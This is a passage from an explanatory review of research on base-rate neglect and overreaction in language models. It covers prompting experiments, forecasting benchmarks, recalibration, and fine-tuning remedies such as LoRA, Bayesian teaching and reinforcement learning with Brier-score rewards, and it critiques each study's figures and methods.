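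Jeoung and colleagues tested three prompts against exaggerated differences between Republicans and Democrats. One explained representativeness before the question. Another showed the model its first answer with the same explanation and asked for a revision. The third only asked for reasons. To measure exaggeration, they took the answer that most distinguished Republicans in the model's responses and calculated

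kappa = (share for Republicans / share for Democrats) / true share of Republicans

The two shares in the first bracket come from the model. If it gives an answer ten times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 20% of real Republicans chose that answer, kappa is 50. The table shows the averages for the election survey.

| | Ordinary prompt | Explanation first | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
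| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Real supporters | 18 | – | – | – |

In the four models with high kappa, every prompt cut it by at least 40%. Asking for reasons reduced kappa about as much as explaining the bias, so the explanation may not have been necessary. In Llama 3 8B, explaining the bias raised kappa from 11 to 17, almost the same as the real supporters' 18. This increase looks harmful by the standard of Jeoung and colleagues, who treat a lower kappa as better.

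Kappa can also fall sharply even when the gap between the parties hardly changes. Suppose a model answers "6" in 18 of 20 runs about Republicans, while in 20 runs about Democrats it answers "6" once and "2" the other 19 times. If a new prompt produces a second "6" for Democrats, kappa halves, but the Democrats' average position moves by only 0.2 points. GPT-4 originally put the parties more than three points apart, so the fall in its kappa from 115 to 27 could make the prompts look more helpful than they were.

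### Asking for a calculation

The smallest change, to a word or two in the question, produced the largest improvement. In the Jason test, GPT-4o had given the base rate almost no weight when the description fitted a stereotype. Li and Rui made this change and again measured how much the odds depended on the base rate. The odds with 75 computer scientists should be 9 times the odds with 25.

| Wording | Description suggests computer science | Description suggests humanities |
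|---|---|---|
| "indicate your probability" (original) | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| "compute" instead of "indicate" | 9.98 | 8.51 |
| "posterior probability" instead of "probability" | 8.79 | 11.71 |
| "posterior" instead of "probability" | 9.48 | 10.79 |

All three changes brought the prior weight close to one (0.97 to 1.12), because they led GPT-4o to work through Bayes' rule step by step.

But using the base rate correctly doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. The calculation also made GPT-4o treat the description of the coding enthusiast as stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 6 instead of 3. Suppose the true ratio is 2, so the correct probabilities are 86% and 40%. GPT-4o's original answers of 78% and 74% would be off by 8 and 34 points, and its calculated answers of 95% and 67% by 9 and 27. The calculation would therefore remove the base-rate neglect but make the answers only slightly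 more accurate on average.

Stronger instructions failed in the Adam test, where the prompt contained no base rates. Li and Rui tried four versions, from a request for the "posterior conditional probability" to an instruction to estimate each part of Bayes' rule and then combine them. GPT-4o had originally given Adam a 62% chance of studying agriculture or veterinary science. With the new prompts it gave 65%, 68%, 59% and 39%. It mentioned Bayes' rule in the first three cases but still judged by resemblance, and it did a calculation only in the last.

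GPT-4o started that calculation from the wrong base rate. When asked separately, it put the field's share of graduate students at 2–4%, but in the calculation it used 10–30%. If the description had a likelihood ratio of 3, a base rate of 4% would give a probability of 11%, while a base rate of 20% would give 43%. A model can therefore follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be far from the correct answer.

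The two tests differ because Jason's prompt supplied the base rate, so GPT-4o only had to use it. For Adam, it had to recall the base rate after reading the description, and the details about plants and animals may have made the field seem more common. The description would then count twice, once in the inflated base rate and again in the likelihood ratio. Li and Rui recommend putting base rates in the prompt. A user who doesn't know the base rate could look it up, or ask the model for it in a separate conversation before sharing the description.

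### Base rates in forecasts of events

Most questions about future events have no agreed base rate, so the forecaster has to choose which past events to count. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts can help with this choice. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 questions were about events between the end of the models' training data and the end of 2024, and the prompts contained no news articles.

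One prompt asked how often similar events had happened in the past and told the model to start from that figure. Another asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" In the main analysis, these prompts improved the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014, but neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of prompts. A simpler test found significant gains of 0.016 and 0.019, but it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent, which can make a chance difference look reliable. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so even the larger gains are modest.

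A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030 in the main analysis and 0.025 in the simpler one. It also moved forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 points to one of 20. The published figures allow a rough check on whether these bolder forecasts were better informed, because

Brier score = 0.25 + average squared distance from 50% − credit for leaning the right way

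The average squared distance rose by about 0.027, almost as much as the score did, so the credit hardly changed and the extra movement was in effect random. If the prompt had only stretched the original forecasts away from 50%, the credit would have grown too, and the score would have worsened by less than 0.01. With no articles to read, the models may have invented both the evidence and its strength, which would add errors at every step.

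Schoenegger and colleagues then tried 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy after the correction. For one prompt, written by superforecasters, the models had to give the odds, then new odds if certain related statements were true, and finally an overall judgment. This prompt worsened the score by 0.023 in the main analysis.

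Stressing base rates may help more when a model reads the news. Lu and Zhang gave the small Qwen model a prompt that stressed base rates and discounted speculative coverage. Its average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. But they also raised the minimum relevance score for articles from 4 to 5 out of 6 and cut the maximum number of articles from ten to five. This model's forecasts tended to be higher when it had more articles, so the stricter filter alone might have lowered them. Testing the prompt and the filter separately would show how much each contributed.

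Most of the gain came from lowering the forecasts overall. Only 15% of the events happened, so lower forecasts cut the average error from 34 to 24 points. The squares of these errors are 0.116 and 0.058, and the difference accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The model ranked 74% of pairs correctly, up only slightly from 72%. Without any news, the same model scored 0.159, so the new prompt and filter did not undo the harm from reading the articles.

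### Counts instead of percentages

People often do better with Bayes' rule when a problem gives counts, such as the 60 librarians and 135 salesmen who fit the description. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already include the base rate, so people don't have to multiply by it.

In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which children aged roughly nine to twelve could not solve such problems when the information was given as probabilities. When it was given as natural frequencies, the oldest children did as well as adults who were given probabilities.

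Araya tested whether reasoning models would use this method in a puzzle for schoolchildren. A girl has left a card in one of three books. It is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat now says that the card is not next to it. In 100 cases, the cat would say this 18 times with the card next to it and 9 times with the card elsewhere, so the card is next to the cat in 18 of those 27 cases, or 67%.

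The models did not use natural frequencies on their own. When the prompt recommended them, or told the models to imagine and count 100 plastic blocks, the models used them inconsistently and tended to return to symbols and formulas. This is weak evidence about whether counts would improve their answers, because it comes from one puzzle. The models also had to work out from coordinates which book was next to the cat, so a wrong answer could come from a geometry error. The prompt ended by asking whether "book 3", the correct choice, was right, so a model could agree without solving the puzzle.

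A better test would state the same problems in percentages and in counts, use many different numbers, and stop the model from writing out a calculation. If it could write one out, a model that can use the formula would do equally well with both formats.

Formats that help people may not help models in the same way. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o past stock performance either as a line of prices or as bars of returns. It forecast higher returns after seeing the bars, whereas people in an earlier study expected lower ones. Asking for a future price instead of a return made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts, though it does affect people's. GPT-4o's forecast ranges remained too narrow when the researchers asked it to assign probabilities to a set of possible returns instead of giving a low and a high figure.

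### A separate forecast for each article

A researcher can also change how much a model reads at once. Lu and Zhang had Qwen make one forecast from each article and one without any, then took the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to removing the optimism that came from seeing many articles together.

The takeover example shows why this can work. If ten reports describe the same talks, each would produce a forecast of 21%, so the median forecast would also be 21%. Treating the reports as independent would give 91%.

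But the median, which protects against repetition, also discards rare, highly diagnostic evidence. Suppose nine articles report talks and the tenth reports a signed contract, which by itself should raise the forecast to 88%. Nine of the eleven forecasts would be 21%, so the median would be 21% too. A program could avoid both overcounting repeated facts and discarding the contract if it grouped articles reporting the same fact, then combined the groups by their likelihood ratios, though it would need good estimates of those ratios.

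### Recalibrating finished forecasts

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts after it makes them, without changing the model. A researcher checks how often past events happened at each probability the model gave, then replaces new forecasts with those frequencies. If events the model put at 60% happened 40% of the time, its next forecast of 60% becomes 40%.

This can remove a large average error. Qwen's forecasts with news were 34 points too high on average, and subtracting 34 points from each would improve its Brier score from 0.250 to about 0.134. Raising any negative results to zero would help slightly more. But always forecasting 15% would score better, at 0.127. A correction that varied with the size of the forecast could improve on subtracting a fixed amount. If it kept the forecasts in the same order, though, Qwen would still rank only 72% of pairs correctly.

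Recalibration also cannot distinguish between two equal forecasts made for different reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives the prior a weight of 0.5 but otherwise uses evidence correctly. In a room where 10% of the men are librarians, he hears the quiet, bookish description and says 57%, when the correct answer is 31%. In another room, half the men are librarians, and he learns only that the man wears glasses, as 40% of the librarians and 30% of the salesmen do. He again says 57%, which is correct this time because underweighting the prior has no effect when the prior odds are even.

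If he forecasts 57% equally often in each room, 44% of the men who get that forecast are librarians, so recalibration would change 57% to 44% in both rooms. This would calibrate his forecasts and remove the average error, but they would be too high in the first room and too low in the second because the base rate would still have too little influence.

To correct the weighting itself, a researcher needs to know the base rate behind each forecast and the forecaster's prior weight, b. The missing part of the prior can then be restored:

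corrected odds = stated odds × (prior odds)^(1 − b)

In the first room, the formula multiplies odds of 4 to 3 by 1/3, which gives 4 to 9, or the correct 31%. In the second room, it leaves 57% unchanged. The formula works only if b is stable, and GPT-4o's b varied in Li and Rui's original test. A correction based on GPT-4o's weight of 0.1 for the coding enthusiast would change its sensible answer of 25% for the bland description to 11%.

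## Training as a cause and as a remedy

Further training, unlike recalibration, changes a model's internal numbers, so it could in principle correct how the model weighs evidence. Training may also cause the errors. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages, and researchers have proposed causes in both. In pretraining, the chatbot learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In post-training, it learns from example answers and from people's preferences between answers.

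### Where the errors might come from

Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to human writing in the pretraining text, which includes financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, where writers often expect recent trends to continue. The people who later rate a model's answers may share that expectation and reinforce it in the model.

This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They argue that the error must lie in the model's internal numbers because prompts failed to remove it. But those numbers affect everything a model does, and a warning about extrapolation did help, cutting the effect of the latest month's return on Qwen3-32B's forecast from 0.394 to 0.234. Market commentary also can't fully explain the error, since GPT-4o extrapolated almost as much when the prompt presented stock returns as changes in cash flow. A direct test would be to train two small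 models from scratch, one of them on text without market commentary, and compare their forecasts.

Li and Rui suspect preference training. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It does this by minimising

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. Li and Rui point out that each comparison contains one preferred and one rejected answer, however common each kind is. They conjecture that this teaches models to look for distinguishing features and ignore base rates.

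The weakness of this argument is that the formula leaves out a different base rate, the share of answers that are good rather than the share of people in the room who are librarians. If raters prefer "31%" to "57%" in the librarian problem, training with the same formula teaches the model to use the base rate. Raters who neglect base rates themselves would teach it to ignore the base rate, so their preferences seem a more likely cause of the neglect than the formula.

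Li and Rui also conjecture that models follow Bayes' rule when a problem resembles the worked exercises in their training data. This fits the Jason test, where replacing "indicate" with "compute" led GPT-4o to do a full calculation. The resemblance can't be only in the wording, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well with ponds and fish as with cages and balls. A researcher could test the conjecture by keeping the numbers fixed while making a problem look less and less like an exercise, for example by scattering the percentages through a long letter. If models rely on memorised solutions, their accuracy should fall even though the calculation is the same.

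### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training would help locate the cause. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reports cognitive biases in models trained to follow instructions, but leaves open whether they began in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this by swapping the instruction data between different pretrained models. A bias should follow the instruction data to the new model if it comes from that data, and stay with the original model if it comes from pretraining. The paper concludes that biases begin mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. This finding is about cognitive biases in general, and base-rate neglect could be an exception.

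In the coin-flip experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the weight on earlier flips was lower after post-training for Llama 3.1 8B (0.47, compared with 0.88 before) and Gemma 2 2B, but higher for Mistral 7B. So post-training can change how much weight a model gives to earlier evidence, but not always in the same direction.

Post-training has several steps, so these figures can't isolate the effect of preference training. To test Li and Rui's conjecture, a developer could run the Jason test immediately before and after preference training. If the conjecture is right, the prior weight should fall.

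### Low-rank fine-tuning

Whatever the cause, more training may still correct the error. Gao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour without altering most of its internal numbers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and repeatedly multiplies such lists by large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, its output is Wx. LoRA works as follows:

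1. Freeze W, and add two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the output becomes Wx + BAx.
2. Set B to zero, so that the model initially behaves exactly as before.
3. Show the model a training prompt and adjust A and B slightly to make the target answer more probable. Repeat with many prompts.
4. Regularly test the model on separate validation examples, and stop when it no longer improves.
5. Add BA to W, which leaves the finished model no larger than the original.

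If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The low rank also limits what training can change, because A reduces each list to eight numbers and B's output depends only on those. Gao and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars to train less than 1% as many numbers as the full model contains.

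### Correcting forecasts of a series

For the experiment with artificial series, Gao and colleagues generated 128 series at each of six levels of persistence, which gave about 30,000 training examples. The target in each example was the best possible forecast rather than the next value in the series. After training, the slope of the error-revision regression was −0.073 for series with no persistence and −0.027 for those with a persistence of one. All six slopes had been statistically significant before training, but none was afterward.

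The spread of the forecasts shows more clearly what changed. The table gives standard deviations for forecasts one and two periods ahead. The design determines the best possible values.

| Persistence (rho) | One ahead: best | Before training | After training | Two ahead: best | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
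| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

Training largely corrected the model's forecasts one period ahead, but not its forecasts two periods ahead. When the series has no persistence, every forecast should be 0, but the trained model's forecasts two periods ahead averaged 6 and still varied widely.

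These remaining errors also help explain why the slope is so close to zero. A revision is the new forecast minus the old one, so errors in the old forecast make revisions larger without affecting the error of the new one. If the two forecasts vary independently, the standard deviations for a rho of 0 imply a slope of about −0.1. If the forecasts two periods ahead had been perfect, the slope would have been −1, even though the model would have been more accurate. The narrower spread of the one-period forecasts is therefore better evidence of a correction than the slope.

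The test series were new, but they had the same six levels of persistence, the same shock size and the same long-run mean of zero as the training series, so the model may have learned only to pull its forecasts towards zero. Testing it on a series with a mean of 100 and no persistence would show whether it had. After a value of 150, the best forecast is 100, and a model that had learned to pull towards zero would forecast less than that.

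### Correction or overcorrection in stock returns

Gao and colleagues trained the same original model separately on stock returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. Nobody knows the rational forecast of a stock's return, so the targets were the returns that followed. The table shows how much one extra percentage point of return in a past month changed the model's forecast and the actual return in the next month.

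| Month of the higher return | Forecast before training | Forecast after training | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| One month earlier | +0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
| Two months earlier | +0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| Three months earlier | +0.038 | −0.022 | −0.017 |

Training removed about five sixths of the error in the response to the latest month, but it overcorrected, and the model now predicts a reversal 2.5 times as large as the one that occurred. The actual reversal is uncertain, but the model's prediction of −0.120 is outside its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about −0.10 to zero. Diagnostic expectations with a theta of 1.5 would produce this exaggeration. A simpler explanation is that reversals were stronger in the training years, which included the financial crisis.

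After training, the model's average forecast also rose from 1.1% to 2.9% a month, while the actual average was 1.1%. When the trained model forecast one percentage point more for one stock than for another, the first did better by only about 0.14 points. This is an improvement, because the stock with the higher forecast did slightly worse before training, but the differences between forecasts are still about seven times too large. Forecasting 1.1% for every stock in every month would probably have produced smaller squared errors.

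To test what the stock-trained model has learned, researchers could give it an artificial series with high persistence. If it still predicts reversals, it has learned a fact about stocks rather than how to judge what the latest value implies.

### Training on a formula for combining news

Wang and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with LoRA to correct how it combined a prior forecast of 3% with two updates, one personal and one national. They describe a target rule that gives the prior a weight of 0.4, the personal update 0.4 and the national update 0.2, and they generated 1,000 examples. The table compares the model's average household forecasts with this rule and with a version of it that gives the prior a weight of one.

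| Personal, national update | Before training | After training | Described rule | Prior weight of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5%, +5% | 9.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| −5%, −5% | −6.9% | −0.5% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| +5%, −5% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| −5%, +5% | −1.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Wang and Liu conclude that training reduced the bias without removing it, partly because the estimated weights still add up to 1.59 instead of 1. But the model's answers match the last column almost exactly, and the weights behind that column add up to 1.6. The training examples probably used those weights, in which case the household model reproduced the pattern in its training examples almost perfectly. Its only visible error was that its forecasts were too low after two bad updates. This error was larger in the chief executive role, where the average forecast after two bad updates was −1.9%.

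The test used the same kind of scenarios as the training, and three of the four household answers were identical in every run, so a model that had memorised four answers would do as well. Changing the prior to 2% and the updates to 1% would show whether the trained model had learned a rule.

### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious attempt to teach a general skill. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which stays fixed across rounds and which the model never sees. An ideal "Bayesian Assistant" starts by treating all the sets as equally likely, updates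 their probabilities after each choice and recommends accordingly.

Without training on this task, models learned little from the users' choices. Gemma 2 9B chose the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, while guessing would give 33%. Llama 3 70B did better, improving from 45% to 58%, and people improved from 39% to 47%. Longer conversations and step-by-step reasoning helped little. Models with only pretraining also failed to improve, so post-training cannot be the sole cause.

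Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. One version learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other from the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

| | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
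| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% → 81% | – | – |

The Bayesian Assistant's answers, though sometimes wrong, teach the model better than the oracle's correct ones because they depend only on information the model also has. After one round, two users with different preferences may have made the same choice. The oracle would then recommend different flights to them, and because nothing in the conversation explains the difference, it is noise in the training data. The Bayesian Assistant gives both users the same recommendation. Gao and colleagues' two experiments differ in the same way, since their targets for the artificial series contained no noise and their stock returns contained a great deal.

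### How far Bayesian teaching carries over

The training also helped with tasks that the models had not practised. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy in recommending hotels was 37% without training, 53% after training on correct flights and 66% after Bayesian training. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The models also improved over successive rounds when the users were 500 human participants, although the gains were smaller because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), Google Research's account of the work, concludes that the skills are not specific to one task.

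That is true of the subject matter, but the evidence was always of the same kind, a series of choices from which the model inferred someone's tastes. The flight task also can't show whether a model exaggerates evidence. A simulated user always picks the best flight according to his preferences, so each choice is either possible or impossible under a given set of preferences. A judge with any positive evidence weight eliminates the same impossible sets as Bayes' rule does. The prior weight makes no difference either, because all sets start equally likely.

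Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have taught the models to keep track of evidence, which they had hardly done before, but it may not have taught them how strongly to weigh it. The best sign that it did is that the trained models learned more from informative choices than from uninformative ones, which the original Gemma did not. A version of the task in which users sometimes choose at random, at a known rate, would give each choice a finite likelihood ratio and allow a proper test.

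*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained Gemma models had learned more than a pattern of answers. The researchers used the models' internal numbers to estimate what each model had inferred about a user's preferences. They then altered those numbers to represent different preferences and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The Bayesian-trained model passed 77% of the time and the oracle-trained model 52%, which is about chance. So the Bayesian-trained model at least partly uses its estimate of the user's preferences. Whether it would do so in other tasks is untested.

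### Rewards for accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning does not require an ideal answer to copy. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones that score best more likely. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems with known posteriors and gave each answer a reward of

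1 − (stated probability − correct probability)²

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on tables of past cases, weather reports and clinical notes. Its probabilities improved in all three, but its decisions improved less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. When they rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved but the probabilities barely did.

The gains carried over to decisions with new costs, and in the clinical task some carried over to a choice with a third option. Sun and colleagues leave transfer between kinds of evidence to later work. They could begin by giving the clinical notes to the model trained on weather reports.

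Newer models were also tested without further training. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions when the tables contained at most one feature. With five features, Gemini and Claude made errors, mostly in their probabilities. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, because the prompt did not state how the features affected the outcome and the models may have assumed a different relationship.

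Nobody knows the correct probability of a real event, so the reward has to depend on what happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose the correct probability is 31%. A forecast of 31% has an average penalty of 0.21, and an exaggerated forecast of 57% has an average penalty of 0.28, so the correct forecast does better in the long run. But when the event happens, which is 31% of the time, the exaggerated forecast gets the smaller penalty, at 0.18 against 0.48. The model therefore needs many questions to learn that exaggerating is a mistake.

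Later projects provide more questions or more feedback on each one. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions generated from news. Combining the Brier score with a reward for the right answer worked better than the Brier score alone, which gives a model little reason to search for the answer to a hard question when its confidence is low. *FutureWorld* (2026) rewards the model on open questions once their outcomes are known. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a model's scores over several forecast dates. This comes closest to training a model in how to revise its forecasts, because a model that jumps to 74% on a weak article loses points on average even if it corrects itself later.

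The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with such rewards matched the accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. This does not show that the model weighs evidence better, because training could teach it simply to lower every forecast by the same amount. That change alone could have cut the Brier score of the small Qwen model in Lu and Zhang's experiment by almost half. The survey recommends comparing this kind of training with ordinary recalibration, using the same data and computing budget. Another useful test would be to give the model one article at a time, before and after training, and measure how far its forecasts move.

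### Changing a model while it runs

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B without training them. They calculated the average difference between the models' internal numbers after prompts that encouraged a bias and after prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference from the internal numbers while the models were answering. This technique, known as activation steering, reduced the share of biased answers by 28% in the group of tests that includes base-rate problems.

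Steering does not seem to target a particular error, however. Directions chosen at random worked almost as well, and directions derived from one family of biases worked about as well on other families. For the group with base-rate problems, steering also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 percentage points. The prompt meant to discourage bias included the claim that examples of similar past situations "do not reliably predict future performance", which is poor advice for a forecaster who should be using base rates.

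### A test with a different kind of evidence

To find out whether training had corrected a general habit, a researcher could train a model on urn problems and test it on problems involving a witness's record, a personal description and a series of numbers. The researcher would need to know the likelihood ratios in each case, and would estimate the prior weight and the evidence weight before and after training. If only the urn answers improved, the model would have learned to solve urn problems without correcting the general habit.

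The test should also include problems where the original model reacts too little. Suppose a model, like people, tends to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and training on weak evidence makes it cut every reaction by a third. With a deck that has 52.5% of one suit, the training would correct its error almost exactly. With a 95% deck, its answer would fall from 88% to 79%, when the correct answer is 95%.
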